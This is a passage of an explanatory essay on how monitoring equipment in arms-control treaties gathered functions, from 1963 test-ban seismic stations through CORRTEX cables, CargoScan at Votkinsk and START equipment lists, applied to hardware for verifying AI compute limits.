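# Requirement creep in negotiated monitoring equipment: the arms-control record and AI verification hardware

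## Why monitoring equipment gathers functions, and why that matters

Arms-control agreements often depend on equipment such as seismometers, cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which let one state check on another's territory that the other is complying. Governments negotiate over these instruments as well as over the weapons. The monitoring state, or *inspecting party*, usually wants an instrument to do more, while the *inspected party*, whose sites, weapons or computers are observed, usually wants it to do less. *Requirement creep* is growth in what a device must or may do, either during the negotiation or after signature. Examples run from the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s to the hardware that engineers had designed by 2026 to check limits on artificial intelligence.

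One early example is the "black box" discussed in the 1963 talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. It was an unmanned seismic station with sealed recording equipment, for use in earthquake zones under foreign or international supervision. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev had offered three visits a year, and the Americans were asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Soviet Union favoured the boxes as a solution to the deadlock over inspection, while the United States saw them as a supplement to inspectors and to its own detection network.

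On 16 January 1963 William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, read the Soviet delegation an outline of what a seismic station in the United States might contain. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, it would have two three-component seismometers, one for short-period and one for long-period waves, with provision for timing and calibration and a recorder that could hold two or three months of data. Foster expected the equipment in the two countries to be much the same. The Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin thought three stations in each country "completely sufficient", but Foster said three were too few. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

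Foster's sketch was a draft of a *function list*, the agreed statement of everything a monitoring device may measure, compute, store and send. A *closed list* permits only the functions it names, while an *open list* includes a general clause under which a body or a party can add more. The Soviet Union argued on principle for something like a closed list. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the principle as Soviet negotiators understood it, which was that verification should gather only what a treaty's specific obligations require. American officials preferred vagueness, at least for their own satellites and listening posts. They declined to define these "national technical means" in the arms treaties of the 1970s because an incomplete list would cast doubt on every system it left out. The vagueness left room for new technology,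 but it also led the two governments to argue over which kinds of collection the treaties protected.

### Two assurances from one device

A dispute over cameras in Iran shows what each side needs before it will accept a monitoring device. In June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack damaged cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had installed at a workshop in Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts. Iran took the cameras down. When the agency examined them in September, it found that one was missing its data storage unit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. Iran alleged, without offering evidence, that the saboteurs had used the cameras in the attack. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called the idea "simply absurd" in an interview that TribLive carried.

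To resolve the impasse, the IAEA agreed to give Iran a sample camera and related technical information, which Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse with inspectors present, according to the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). This is *host certification*, the inspected party's assurance that a device is safe and reveals nothing beyond the agreed result. *Authentication* is the inspecting party's assurance that the device is genuine and reports truthfully. Grossi addressed both when he took a camera apart for journalists that week. The Jerusalem Post reported his two main points, that the camera had no network connection and that any physical tampering would leave a trace. The first reassures a host worried about spying, and the second helps inspectors tell whether the host tampered with the camera in their absence.

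Both assurances depend on the device's *trusted computing base*, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security claims to hold. In a surveillance camera, that would include the image sensor, the memory, the software and whatever reveals tampering. A new function normally enlarges this base, which gives two sets of suspicious examiners more to check.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse

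A host may object to monitoring even if it is not cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why, using a bargaining model in which one state may arm and another may watch it. They can reach a deal only if monitoring is likely enough to expose cheating and does not reveal so much that the watching state gains too large a military advantage. The paper calls the tension between these conditions the transparency–security trade-off.

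The simplest version of the model has no cooperative monitoring: the watching state relies on its own intelligence. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what a state stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it stands to gain. If λ is 0.1, the bracket is 0.28 when the watcher catches one attempt in five and 0.82 when it catches four in five, so the threat of losing the deal weighs almost three times as much.

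Inspectors and instruments raise τ. But in the model, opening up to them can also worsen the arming state's prospects in a later conflict and improve the watching state's. Past some point, the watching state does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that, the two states can't reach a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in different settings. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have shown the United States, which was backing attempts to overthrow him, where his protection was weak. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want other countries to know. The 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles is a contrasting case. American officials first proposed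 inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that they could not tolerate Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They turned to a narrower plan to place a sensor at one Soviet missile plant. The sensor would reveal whether a departing missile was of the banned type while keeping the details of other missiles hidden. CargoScan, an X-ray machine, was later built for this job.

These cases mostly concern access by people, but the argument extends easily to a single instrument. Missiles on test flights radio back engineering data, called telemetry, which the other side can intercept. The SALT II treaty limited how much weight a missile could carry. SIPRI points out that the data needed to work this out also help an analyst estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. An antenna collecting data to check the weight limit would therefore also collect information about accuracy.

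Some technologies make the trade-off harsher. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, look at two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An inspector therefore has to see more of the fermenter to learn what it is used for, and in doing so sees more that is unrelated to the inspection. This is a problem for equipment designers, because the inspecting party has the strongest reasons to request another function where the host has the most to lose by agreeing. Daley concedes that this doesn't fully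 explain the case of biological weapons, where talks on verifying the ban also failed over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

### Where the new functions come from

Four things make a function list grow, and a determined negotiator can resist some of them more easily than others.

Monitoring equipment gathers functions as inspectors try to close loopholes. The clearest worked example is *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, which Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in the second half of 1962. Wiesner estimated that 100 unmanned stations would cut the number of unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.0 in the Soviet Union from 75 a year to perhaps 20. The stations would have to resist tampering, which he thought feasible. But the Soviets could install even tamper-proof equipment so that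 an explosion looked like an earthquake, so someone would have to inspect the installation and then the maintenance. Fully inspecting 100 stations would have been more intrusive than the inspection quotas already under discussion. Random visits would have required fewer inspections. If the Soviets rigged one station in ten, ten visits a year would have about two chances in three of finding a bad one (1 − 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.65). Even so, Wiesner advised Kennedy to leave the idea out of the American position.

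Wiesner also foresaw that a treaty's opponents would be the ones to point out the installation problem, which was real but would also have been useful to them. Daley expects something similar in arguments over AI, where he sees secrecy and suspicion reinforcing each other. He expects some objections to expose defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

Host states also add functions, though they usually start out wanting few. A state that cannot keep a device out will want additions that protect its secrets, such as a shutter, a delay before data leave the site, or a circuit that reduces a sensitive measurement to a yes or a no. The inspecting party then has to authenticate each addition, because a component that can hide secrets could presumably hide evidence too.

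Sometimes equipment gains functions that nobody requested because a part goes out of production and its replacement can do more. In 1963, some American seismic stations recorded on film, photographic paper and magnetic tape. If a treaty had specified those media and lasted sixty years, the parties would have spent much of that time looking for substitutes. A modern recorder has a processor, rewritable memory and quite possibly a network port, so it can do the old job and several others that no negotiator discussed.

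New functions are hardest to refuse when the rule that the device checks has to change. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Better algorithms could let a run below that threshold produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch. Models that reason at length can also gain abilities from computation used after training, with no new run to declare. Daley accepts that what is monitored will have to change as the technology does. Even if the parties have agreed on a closed list of functions, they will then have to reopen it or keep verifying a threshold that no longer serves its purpose.

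### Ability, permission and operator

Negotiators who want to contain this growth can limit what a device is able to do, what it is permitted to do, or who operates it. The Karaj camera had the first two kinds of limit. It could not send pictures out of the workshop because it had no network connection. It would make recordings, but Iran had not yet agreed to let the agency's inspectors watch them. The third kind appears in Foster's sketch, where the station ran by itself on the host's soil and courier-inspectors came every couple of months to collect the data.

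A limit on what a device can do holds even if a party acts in bad faith, provided that the host can open the device and confirm the limit. Rules about what the device may do are easier to write into a treaty but also easier to abuse. If a camera contains a radio that nobody may switch on, one software change could be enough to start it transmitting. Changing the operator doesn't change what the device can do, only whose conduct the other side has to worry about. A function list that records only permissions can therefore stay the same length for years while spare parts add new abilities to the device.

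### Counting the pairs

An added function takes more effort to check than it would by itself, because it may interact with the functions already there. For example, a seismic station might calibrate itself by feeding a known artificial signal into the instrument, and also store whatever the instrument produces. Each function is harmless alone, but a host who could trigger calibration at a chosen moment might use it to hide the signal of an explosion. An examiner would have to look at the two functions together to notice this.

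Each of n functions can pair with the n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Functions | Pairs that may interact | Pairs added by the last function |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 |

Doubling the list from four functions to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28 and the number of groups of three from 4 to 56. These are possible interactions, not measured flaws, and most of the 28 pairs in a well-made device may be harmless. Engineers can also keep functions apart, for instance by putting them on separate, unconnected circuits, but someone then has to show that the separation holds to an audience that includes the other side's intelligence service. In a later memorandum, Wiesner judged that the black boxes would add relatively little to the capability of the American detection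 system and would "considerably complicate its operation". By then the Soviets would accept three stations and the Americans were asking for seven. Wiesner told Kennedy that the United States could settle for three or give them up.

### Why AI hardware raises the stakes

AI verification hardware is meant to let one state confirm a claim about another's computing, such as that no undeclared training run exceeded an agreed size, without seeing the models, the data or the methods. The main component would be a *verification module*, a chip or attached device that produces evidence about the use of AI computing hardware. Daley notes that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a module inside it would be close to things a state wants to protect. One party might also have to accept a module that its rival's industry had designed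 or manufactured. That state could not rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the chip contains no hidden transmitter or remote off-switch. It would have to inspect the module itself, and every added circuit and line of code would make that more work. Engineers from both sides might be able to fully inspect a module that counts one quantity and signs the result. If the module also has to report its location, classify workloads, accept updates over a network and shut the machine down on command, they might never finish, and the state would then have to rely on a manufacturer it distrusts.

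## Test-ban yield meters and the Votkinsk X-ray machine, 1974 to 1991

The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited them in July 1974, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Each government would monitor the other's tests with its own distant seismometers, with no instruments on the other's territory. To help calibrate the readings, each would supply data about the rock at its test sites and about two past explosions in each distinct area.

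Timerbaev's *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a member of the Soviet delegation, gives one reason for this simplicity. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted a sliding allowance, which Timerbaev remembers as one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The delegation put the idea aside, partly because it would have needed stricter and more complex monitoring than a single yield limit, and Moscow was not ready to accept that.

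Even the single yield limit was hard to check from a distance. An explosion in hard rock produces a stronger seismic signal than an equal explosion in softer rock, and the rock at the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk was harder than Nevada's. A Soviet test within the limit could therefore look too large to an American analyst. Between 1976 and early 1985, the United States sent the Soviet Union 13 inquiries about possible breaches and received 8. *Test ban compliance*, in *Science*, describes the complaint that held up US ratification, which was that remote seismology could not estimate yields accurately enough. The proposed remedy was hydrodynamic measurement, which times the shock wave close to the explosion. The American version was called CORRTEX.

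### How a buried cable measures a bomb

In the CORRTEX method, engineers bury an electrical cable near the explosive and run it to a recorder on the surface. The recorder sends pulses down the cable, and they echo from the far end. When the explosive detonates, the advancing shock front crushes and shortens the cable, so each echo returns sooner. The timing of an echo gives the position of the front at that moment.

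A bigger explosion drives the front out faster. To turn the positions into a yield, analysts use a scaling rule: an explosion with eight times the yield produces the same shock at twice the distance and after twice the time. If R is the distance the front has travelled, t is the time since the explosion and W is the yield, then

R / W^(1/3) = f(t / W^(1/3))

where the function f depends on the rock. Suppose, as a rough approximation for hard rock, that the distance grows with the square root of time. Then R = aW^(1/6)t^(1/2), with a constant a for the rock, and solving for the yield gives

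W = (R / (a√t))^6

Because of the sixth power, an error of 1 per cent in the distance becomes an error of about 6 per cent in the yield. The treaty texts therefore devote many pages to the diameter of drill holes, the density of the material packed into them and the right to survey them again once the cable is in place.

### The 1976 equipment rules

The two governments first agreed to measure yields this way in the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which covered explosions for civil engineering. The Soviet Union was using such explosions to develop gas fields and create underground storage, and wanted to continue. Since no one could distinguish a peaceful explosive from a weapon, the treaty limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, the same as a weapon test. It allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. Distant seismometers could not distinguish the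 explosions within a group, so one could exceed 150 kilotons undetected.

The negotiators dealt with this by giving observers more to do as the total yield rose. *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* set out the steps for American allies.

| Planned total yield | What the other side's observers could do |
|---|---|
| Under 100 kilotons | Nothing on site; the host supplied data |
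| 100 to 150 kilotons | Attend if both sides agreed, and check the geology |
| 150 to 500 kilotons, groups only | Attend by right and measure each explosion with a cable |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons, groups only | Do all this and set up a local network of seismometers |

Each added function was meant to counter a particular way of cheating. The seismometers, for example, were included because a very large group of explosions might mask an extra one that the host had not declared.

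The Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* describes a complete set of yield-measuring equipment in three entries: the sensing elements and their cables, the control centre with its power supplies, and the instruments and spare parts needed to keep the rest working. A separate, open-ended clause required the host to provide field glasses, surveying optics, short-range radios and "other items which may be specified by the other Party". An open-ended list is less dangerous to a host when the host supplies the hardware, because the visitors can't have hidden anything in it.

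The protocol relied on duplicates for equipment that the visitors brought. The visitors had to hand over one complete set, with its design information, 150 days before the host began placing the explosives. The host could study it for about two months. Two more sets then arrived in sealed containers, and the host chose one for the visitors to use and kept the other to examine. The chosen set had two recorders running at once. After the explosion, both sides took copies of the data, and a draw decided which recorder the visitors would take home. The host could hold the other for up to 30 days.

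The host's workers lowered the observers' cable into the same hole as the explosive. The protocol forbade observers to seek access to the inside of the explosive's canister "by physical, visual or technical means". It did not require any component that would stop the cable from carrying more information than it should, so the host had to rely on observers to obey the rule. The rule was never tested, because the Soviet Union set off its last peaceful explosion in 1988, before the treaty came into force in December 1990 with a new protocol.

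### The joint experiment of 1988

Before writing the new protocols, the two governments tried out their methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each side measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with opening the way to ratification, because it let experts from each country assess how the other measured yield.

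The American explosion may have exceeded the limit that the method was supposed to check. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the work, told a Russian newspaper in 2005 that the parties had agreed on a ceiling of 150 kilotons and that the Nevada explosion reached 180. Timerbaev, who repeats the figure, adds that the Americans were very upset and asked the Soviets not to discuss it publicly. The figure comes from one participant 17 years after the event, so it needs some caution. To distinguish 180 kilotons from 150, the cable had to detect a difference of about 3 per cent in how far the shock front travelled in a given time, under the square-root approximation (1.2 to the power of one sixth is roughly 1.03). At 20 metres from the bomb, that is about 60 centimetres.

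### What the host feared from the cable

The new protocol for weapon tests, signed on 1 June 1990, moved the visitors' cable out of the bomb's hole. In a standard test, the host drilled a second hole about 11 metres away, and the visitors could put up to six cables in it. Unlike the 1976 rules, the protocol required each cable running to the visitors' recording hut to pass through an "anti-intrusiveness device", which would interrupt any signal unrelated to measuring the yield. The protocol's text is in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974).

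The protocol names no particular secret, but another clause suggests what worried the host. That clause allowed the visitors to take a timing signal from the electromagnetic pulse that the explosion induced in their cables. A long cable near a nuclear explosion acts as an antenna, and the first instants of the pulse it picks up presumably carry information about how the bomb worked, which would interest a weapon designer far more than the yield. The visitors needed to know only when the pulse began.

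The pulse crosses 11 metres of rock almost at once, while the shock front takes much longer, so a switch can block the cable for the first moments and then reconnect it. The protocol's reference to an "interval of interruption" suggests that the devices worked this way. To keep the timing signal, the visitors could fit a separate trigger conditioner to one or two cables for each explosion. The host could monitor and record its output.

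The host supplied the anti-intrusiveness device and had sole control of it once everyone had left the area before the test. Without further safeguards, the host could have used it to cut off the visitors' evidence. Protecting the host therefore led to several protections for the visitors. Both parties had to approve the type of device, neither could touch it unless the other was watching, and equipment inside the visitors' hut monitored how long the interruption lasted.

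Some of the host's protections added no hardware to the measuring equipment. If the visitors brought their own satellite telephone, the host could fit filters to limit its frequencies, disable manual tuning and modify it so that the host could monitor every transmission. Visitors could not carry personal computers, sound recorders or radios of their own around the test site.

### Two sets, one opened

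The 1990 protocol also expanded the host's right to examine equipment. The host could inspect "every component" of the visitors' planned equipment, with electrical diagrams, and had 45 days to approve it or state in writing which characteristics were unacceptable. The permitted grounds for objection were intrusiveness, safety, security and the containment of the explosion. The visitors could then modify the item and resubmit it. At the test site, they had to provide a block diagram of their whole setup. If they changed the setup, the host had a day to object, and they had to return to the approved version if it did.

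The visitors delivered two identical sets of the main equipment for each test they measured by cable. The host chose one set for use, which stayed under both sides' seals, and took the other away for up to 30 days to examine without the visitors present. The rules for cables were stricter. Workers mixed the cables from both sets and divided them at random into two new sets before the host chose. The host could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it examined.

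If the visitors hid an extra circuit in one of the two sets, the host's engineers had an even chance of receiving that set. If the visitors did this in three tests, the host had a seven in eight chance of receiving a rigged set at least once. If they rigged both sets, the host was certain to get one. The host could also inspect the used equipment for 30 days after the measurement. The visitors left with only one of two identical copies of the data, and under the protocol, wiping the equipment's memory did not count as damage.

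The order of these steps protected the visitors too. The host's engineers could dismantle the spare set as soon as it arrived, but they were not alone with the working set until it had been used and both sides had copies of the results. The two sets together therefore provided both host certification and authentication. This depended on the host's engineers being able to recognise a suspicious component, which was reasonable to expect with cables, amplifiers and the computers of 1990.

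### How far the test-ban list grew

In 1974 neither side could bring any instruments to the other's test site. By 1990 the protocol's equipment lists had ten entries for the cable method, seven for seismic stations and four for inspecting the drill holes and the rock. These counts are only a rough guide, since one entry may be a hand tool and another a hut full of computers. The lists were still fairly specific. For instance, the seismic sensors had to record movement in three directions at frequencies from 0.1 to 10 hertz.

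Much of the growth followed from the problem with the rock. Someone had to take samples because analysts could not trust the seismic signal without knowing the geology, and someone had to look for empty spaces near the bomb because these affected the cable's reading. The amount of equipment also depended on the test's layout. If the layout was not standard, the visitors could use up to three holes instead of one. They could add sensors for the pressure and movement of the rock in each hole, with up to 20 cables in total, and could demand a standard test nearby for comparison. A host could limit the equipment around its bomb by keeping to the standard layout.

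One provision is harder to explain as a way to check the limit. The right to use the cable method normally applied to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. But if a country held fewer than two such tests in any of the treaty's first five years, the other side could measure two of its smaller tests. The stated purposes were to build confidence in the protocol and to improve the inspecting party's national technical means, which included distant seismometers. Cable measurements, introduced to check compliance, could now also help calibrate those seismometers, a new use that was helpful for enforcing the treaty.

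Politics in Washington makes the motives harder to judge. The Senate consented unanimously to both treaties on 25 September 1990, after what van der Vink and Paine call a nearly decade-long debate. The Bush administration told senators that it could not consider further limits on testing until after an undefined period of implementation. The doubts about Soviet rock were real, but they were also convenient, because a government that wants to continue testing has a reason to ask for verification that takes a long time to negotiate and try out.

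The list could grow further after 1990. A joint commission could agree on changes to verification procedures, including changes prompted by better technology. Under the protocol, these would not count as amendments, so a new function would need the host's consent but no new Senate vote.

### What CargoScan was for

CargoScan, the X-ray machine at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, had a narrower purpose than the test-ban cables but caused a more serious dispute. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union assembled at the same plant and shipped the same way, in a canister inside a closed railcar. About 30 American inspectors lived at the plant gate to make sure no SS-20 left disguised as an SS-25. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a former missile plant in Magna, Utah.

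The two missiles had second stages of different dimensions, which the machine had to measure. According to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, CargoScan recorded the length and diameter of the second stage of any missile longer than a limit set by the treaty. Soviet officials first declared such a missile, and the inspectors confirmed its size by hand. A cable then pulled the railcar through a building, past a powerful X-ray source.

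An X-ray image of a rocket stage shows more than its length and diameter. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), a recollection by Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, reports Soviet worries that the rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal details of its design. The cable at a test site raised a similar problem, since both instruments could collect more than the agreed measurement.

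The treaty left much of the machine's operation to be settled later. In June 1989, a year after the treaty came into force, Soviet officials still had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, and the Americans had to deliver and test the equipment. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, Soviet officials then had to give a second approval, covering the equipment and the operating procedures, before scanning could begin.

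The Memorandum of Agreement signed on 21 December 1989 should have settled the remaining questions. It had taken the two sides two years to negotiate and ran to 150 pages. Its subjects included the procedures for measuring missiles as they left the plant, the inspecting party's rights over its monitoring equipment, and CargoScan's requirements and installation. Graham and Ifft (1991) report in *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* that most of it filled in procedures, but a few clauses changed the treaty's text. The treaty allowed such changes without new ratification if they were technical and improved its "viability and effectiveness". Graham and Ifft, who both worked on arms control for the US government, found it ironic that the parties had been carrying out the treaty quite successfully while their negotiators were still writing the procedures. They thought that goodwill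 could make up for missing detail, and that detailed rules were a safeguard in case goodwill ran short.

### The crisis of February and March 1990

American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point, citing the treaty and the new memorandum as his authority, but the Soviet side disagreed.

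On 1 March the plant announced that a railcar carrying a missile would leave. The inspectors measured it by hand and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets refused to move the railcar into the X-ray building because they had not yet agreed that the machine was operational. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in another building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments discussed the problem. It stayed there for eight days.

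Lifflander recalls the Soviets saying that the plant's late-delivery penalties from the Defence Ministry had reached $27,000, and asking, half in jest, whether the Americans would help to pay. In Washington, opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms were citing the machine's delays as evidence that the treaty could not be verified.

On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the railcar would leave without a scan and that more would follow. According to an account on the Federation of American Scientists site, Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and invoked a clause that let him ask for the canister to be opened, and the Soviets opened it. Lifflander and the others shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which was consistent with an SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. Two more railcars left that day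 over American objections, inspected by hand but not scanned.

Secretary of State James Baker protested officially to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look for the United States and Lev Kokurin for the Soviet Union. The experts spent five days reviewing the machine's procedures and technical problems and agreed on technical and operational steps. By the end of March the Americans were scanning railcars.

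Neither account of the meeting lists those steps. The history records only that the steps met the Soviet concerns and left CargoScan able to do everything the memorandum allowed. Lifflander writes that the officials "ironed out all the remaining differences". The February objections suggest that the experts dealt with tape handling, who did what during a scan, and radiation safety. It is unclear whether the Americans gave up any way of storing or studying the images, the change that would most interest anyone designing monitoring equipment today.

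### Creep, obstruction or unfinished business

There is a weak case for calling this requirement creep. In 1990 the Americans wanted CargoScan to measure the dimensions of the second stage, as before, but storing the images on tape was arguably a new requirement. Analysts can go back to a taped image later with other questions, which they can't do if the operator reads off a length and then erases the image. If the Soviets thought they had agreed to images being erased and then found them being taped in the X-ray building, they would have seen this as creep. The Americans maintained that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the system and how they operated it.

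Some of the facts are consistent with obstruction. The Soviets raised their objections only two months after signing the memorandum, and three missiles left the plant without a scan. But a government trying to smuggle out banned missiles is unlikely to have opened a canister on request. Doing so gave the inspectors a direct view of a missile, which was arguably more revealing than the measurement the Soviets had refused. They opened only one of the three canisters, however, so this evidence doesn't cover the other two missiles. The quick settlement also counts against a plan to block the machine, and Washington eventually called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

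Unfinished details explain more than either of these. The Americans declared the machine ready based on their own tests, while the Soviets believed that it was not operational until they had agreed that it was. The June 1989 list of remaining work supports the Soviet view, but Peterson's reading of the memorandum supported the American one. A joint acceptance test with written criteria might have prevented the dispute. Without one, the host could use its right of approval to reopen questions that the other side considered closed, for good reasons or bad.

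The inspectors' right to open a canister kept the dispute from becoming worse. It gave them some evidence on 9 March, when the machine could not. It also gave the host a reason not to refuse a scan, because opening the canister exposed more of the missile.

### Counting warheads by their neutrons

Inspectors under the same treaty used a simpler instrument for missiles that were already deployed. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister on its launcher might conceal an SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads to the SS-25's one. After considerable discussion, the Soviets agreed to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from a canister, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

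In the summer of 1989 a special American team visited two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and measured the neutrons from missiles in their canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. The parties used these readings, rather than a calculation of what one warhead or three should emit, as the benchmark for all later inspections. The December memorandum then set out how inspectors would take and compare their measurements.

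The two sides tried the neutron detector together at the host's bases before they signed its procedures. The test-ban cables had a similar trial in 1988, two years before their protocol. But CargoScan's X-ray source arrived at Votkinsk after the memorandum, and the two sides argued at the factory gate over how to operate it. Three cases prove little, and the detector was a much simpler device than CargoScan. Still, a joint trial of CargoScan would have given Soviet officials a chance to object to the tapes before a missile was waiting in the yard.

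During an inspection, the team could measure only the outside of the canister. The host had the right to watch, and each side recorded and processed the data and drew its own graphs. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the parties would treat the missile as not covered by the treaty. If it differed by more, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.

The margin could be as wide as 50 per cent because the detector only had to tell one warhead from three. If every warhead gave off the same number of neutrons, three would exceed the benchmark for one by 200 per cent. The actual gap could have been smaller, since warheads vary and a missile's structure absorbs some of the neutrons, and the wide margin allowed for such differences. It also meant that the inspectors did not need a more precise instrument, which might have revealed more about the warhead. The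 device had no information barrier, a later safeguard that hides the measurement and releases only a yes or no, and both teams saw the readings. START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, also provided for neutron detectors.

Even when every reading was within the margin, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have the host open it. On its own this would have been a weak check, because if one canister in nine held a banned missile, a random choice would find it one time in nine. It was more useful as a check on the neutron detector. If the detector had indicated one warhead and the open canister had revealed an SS-20, the inspectors would have known they could not trust the other readings either.

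## START's itemised equipment lists from 1991

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 31 July 1991, limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers and allowed twelve kinds of on-site inspection. Annex 8 to its Inspection Protocol is a closed list of inspection equipment that specifies quantities. For most site inspections, an American team could bring 15 tape measures, ten plumb bobs, two cameras, eight packs of film and one lens brush. A Soviet team could bring ten tape measures and two packs of film. Each inspector also had a torch, a compass and a pocket calculator with spare batteries. These figures come from the U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a text of the annex that includes changes up to May 2002.

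The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), written for Congress and published two months before START was signed, notes that the specifications of inspection devices often required long, detailed negotiations. The neutron detector for the INF Treaty needed approval from both American export-control officials and the Soviet Union, so the inspecting side had its own reasons to keep advanced technology out of a device. The study also reports that American policymakers sometimes found researchers' proposals unnecessarily complex and costly.

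### A different list for each occasion

Annex 8 has separate lists for different occasions, so inspectors could be allowed to use an instrument in one place but not in another. The table shows three instruments from the American lists.

| Occasion | Cameras | Neutron detectors | Satellite receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most site inspections | 2 | 2 | 2, from the host |
| Counting re-entry vehicles on a missile | None | 2 | 2, from the host |
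| Exhibitions of missile types | 2 | None | None |
| Exhibitions of bombers | 2 | 2 | None |

A re-entry vehicle is the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Inspectors who counted these vehicles worked very close to nuclear weapons and had no camera. If they wanted a neutron reading from another object on the missile's front section, they had to estimate its size by eye for their report. When the host exhibited each missile type so that inspectors could check its dimensions, the inspectors could bring micrometer calipers but no radiation equipment.

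### Receivers supplied by the host

At a missile field, inspectors had to confirm that they were at the silo they had chosen from the treaty's data. They used a satellite navigation receiver that the host supplied, so they had to make sure that it gave accurate positions.

Under the annex, the first inspection team to arrive at an airport serving a missile field could bring two receivers of its own. The two sides then visited four reference points within 20 kilometres of the airport, where each side took readings with two receivers. If at least three of the four receivers agreed, the parties adopted the average of the agreeing readings as the position of that point. On later visits, inspectors could test the host's receivers at two of the four points, one chosen by the host's escort and the other by the team leader. The team leader then sealed two working receivers in a case, the escort carried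 the case to the silo, and an inspector chose which receiver to use.

Two readings "agree" under the annex if they differ by no more than 12 seconds of arc in both latitude and longitude. Twelve seconds of latitude is about 370 metres. Because lines of longitude converge towards the poles, 12 seconds of longitude is about 210 metres at 55 degrees north. If the treaty data give a silo's position only to the nearest minute, the tolerance rises to 60 seconds, or nearly two kilometres of latitude. The negotiators foresaw that a reading might then fit two neighbouring silos, and under the annex inspectors must accept the designated silo anyway.

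A host could have programmed a receiver to give a false position only near one silo, and the receiver would still have passed every test near the airport. Inspectors had other evidence, though, such as their own government's satellite photographs. The annex also didn't make inspections depend on the receivers. If the seal was broken or neither receiver gave a matching position, the team recorded this and continued the inspection.

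*Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the American government's commentary on the 1991 text, explains that in ambiguous situations the host took photographs with the inspectors' camera. An inspector could first check the framing and focus through the viewfinder. The host also held a measuring stick against the object if the inspectors asked.

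### A detector for showing that nothing is there

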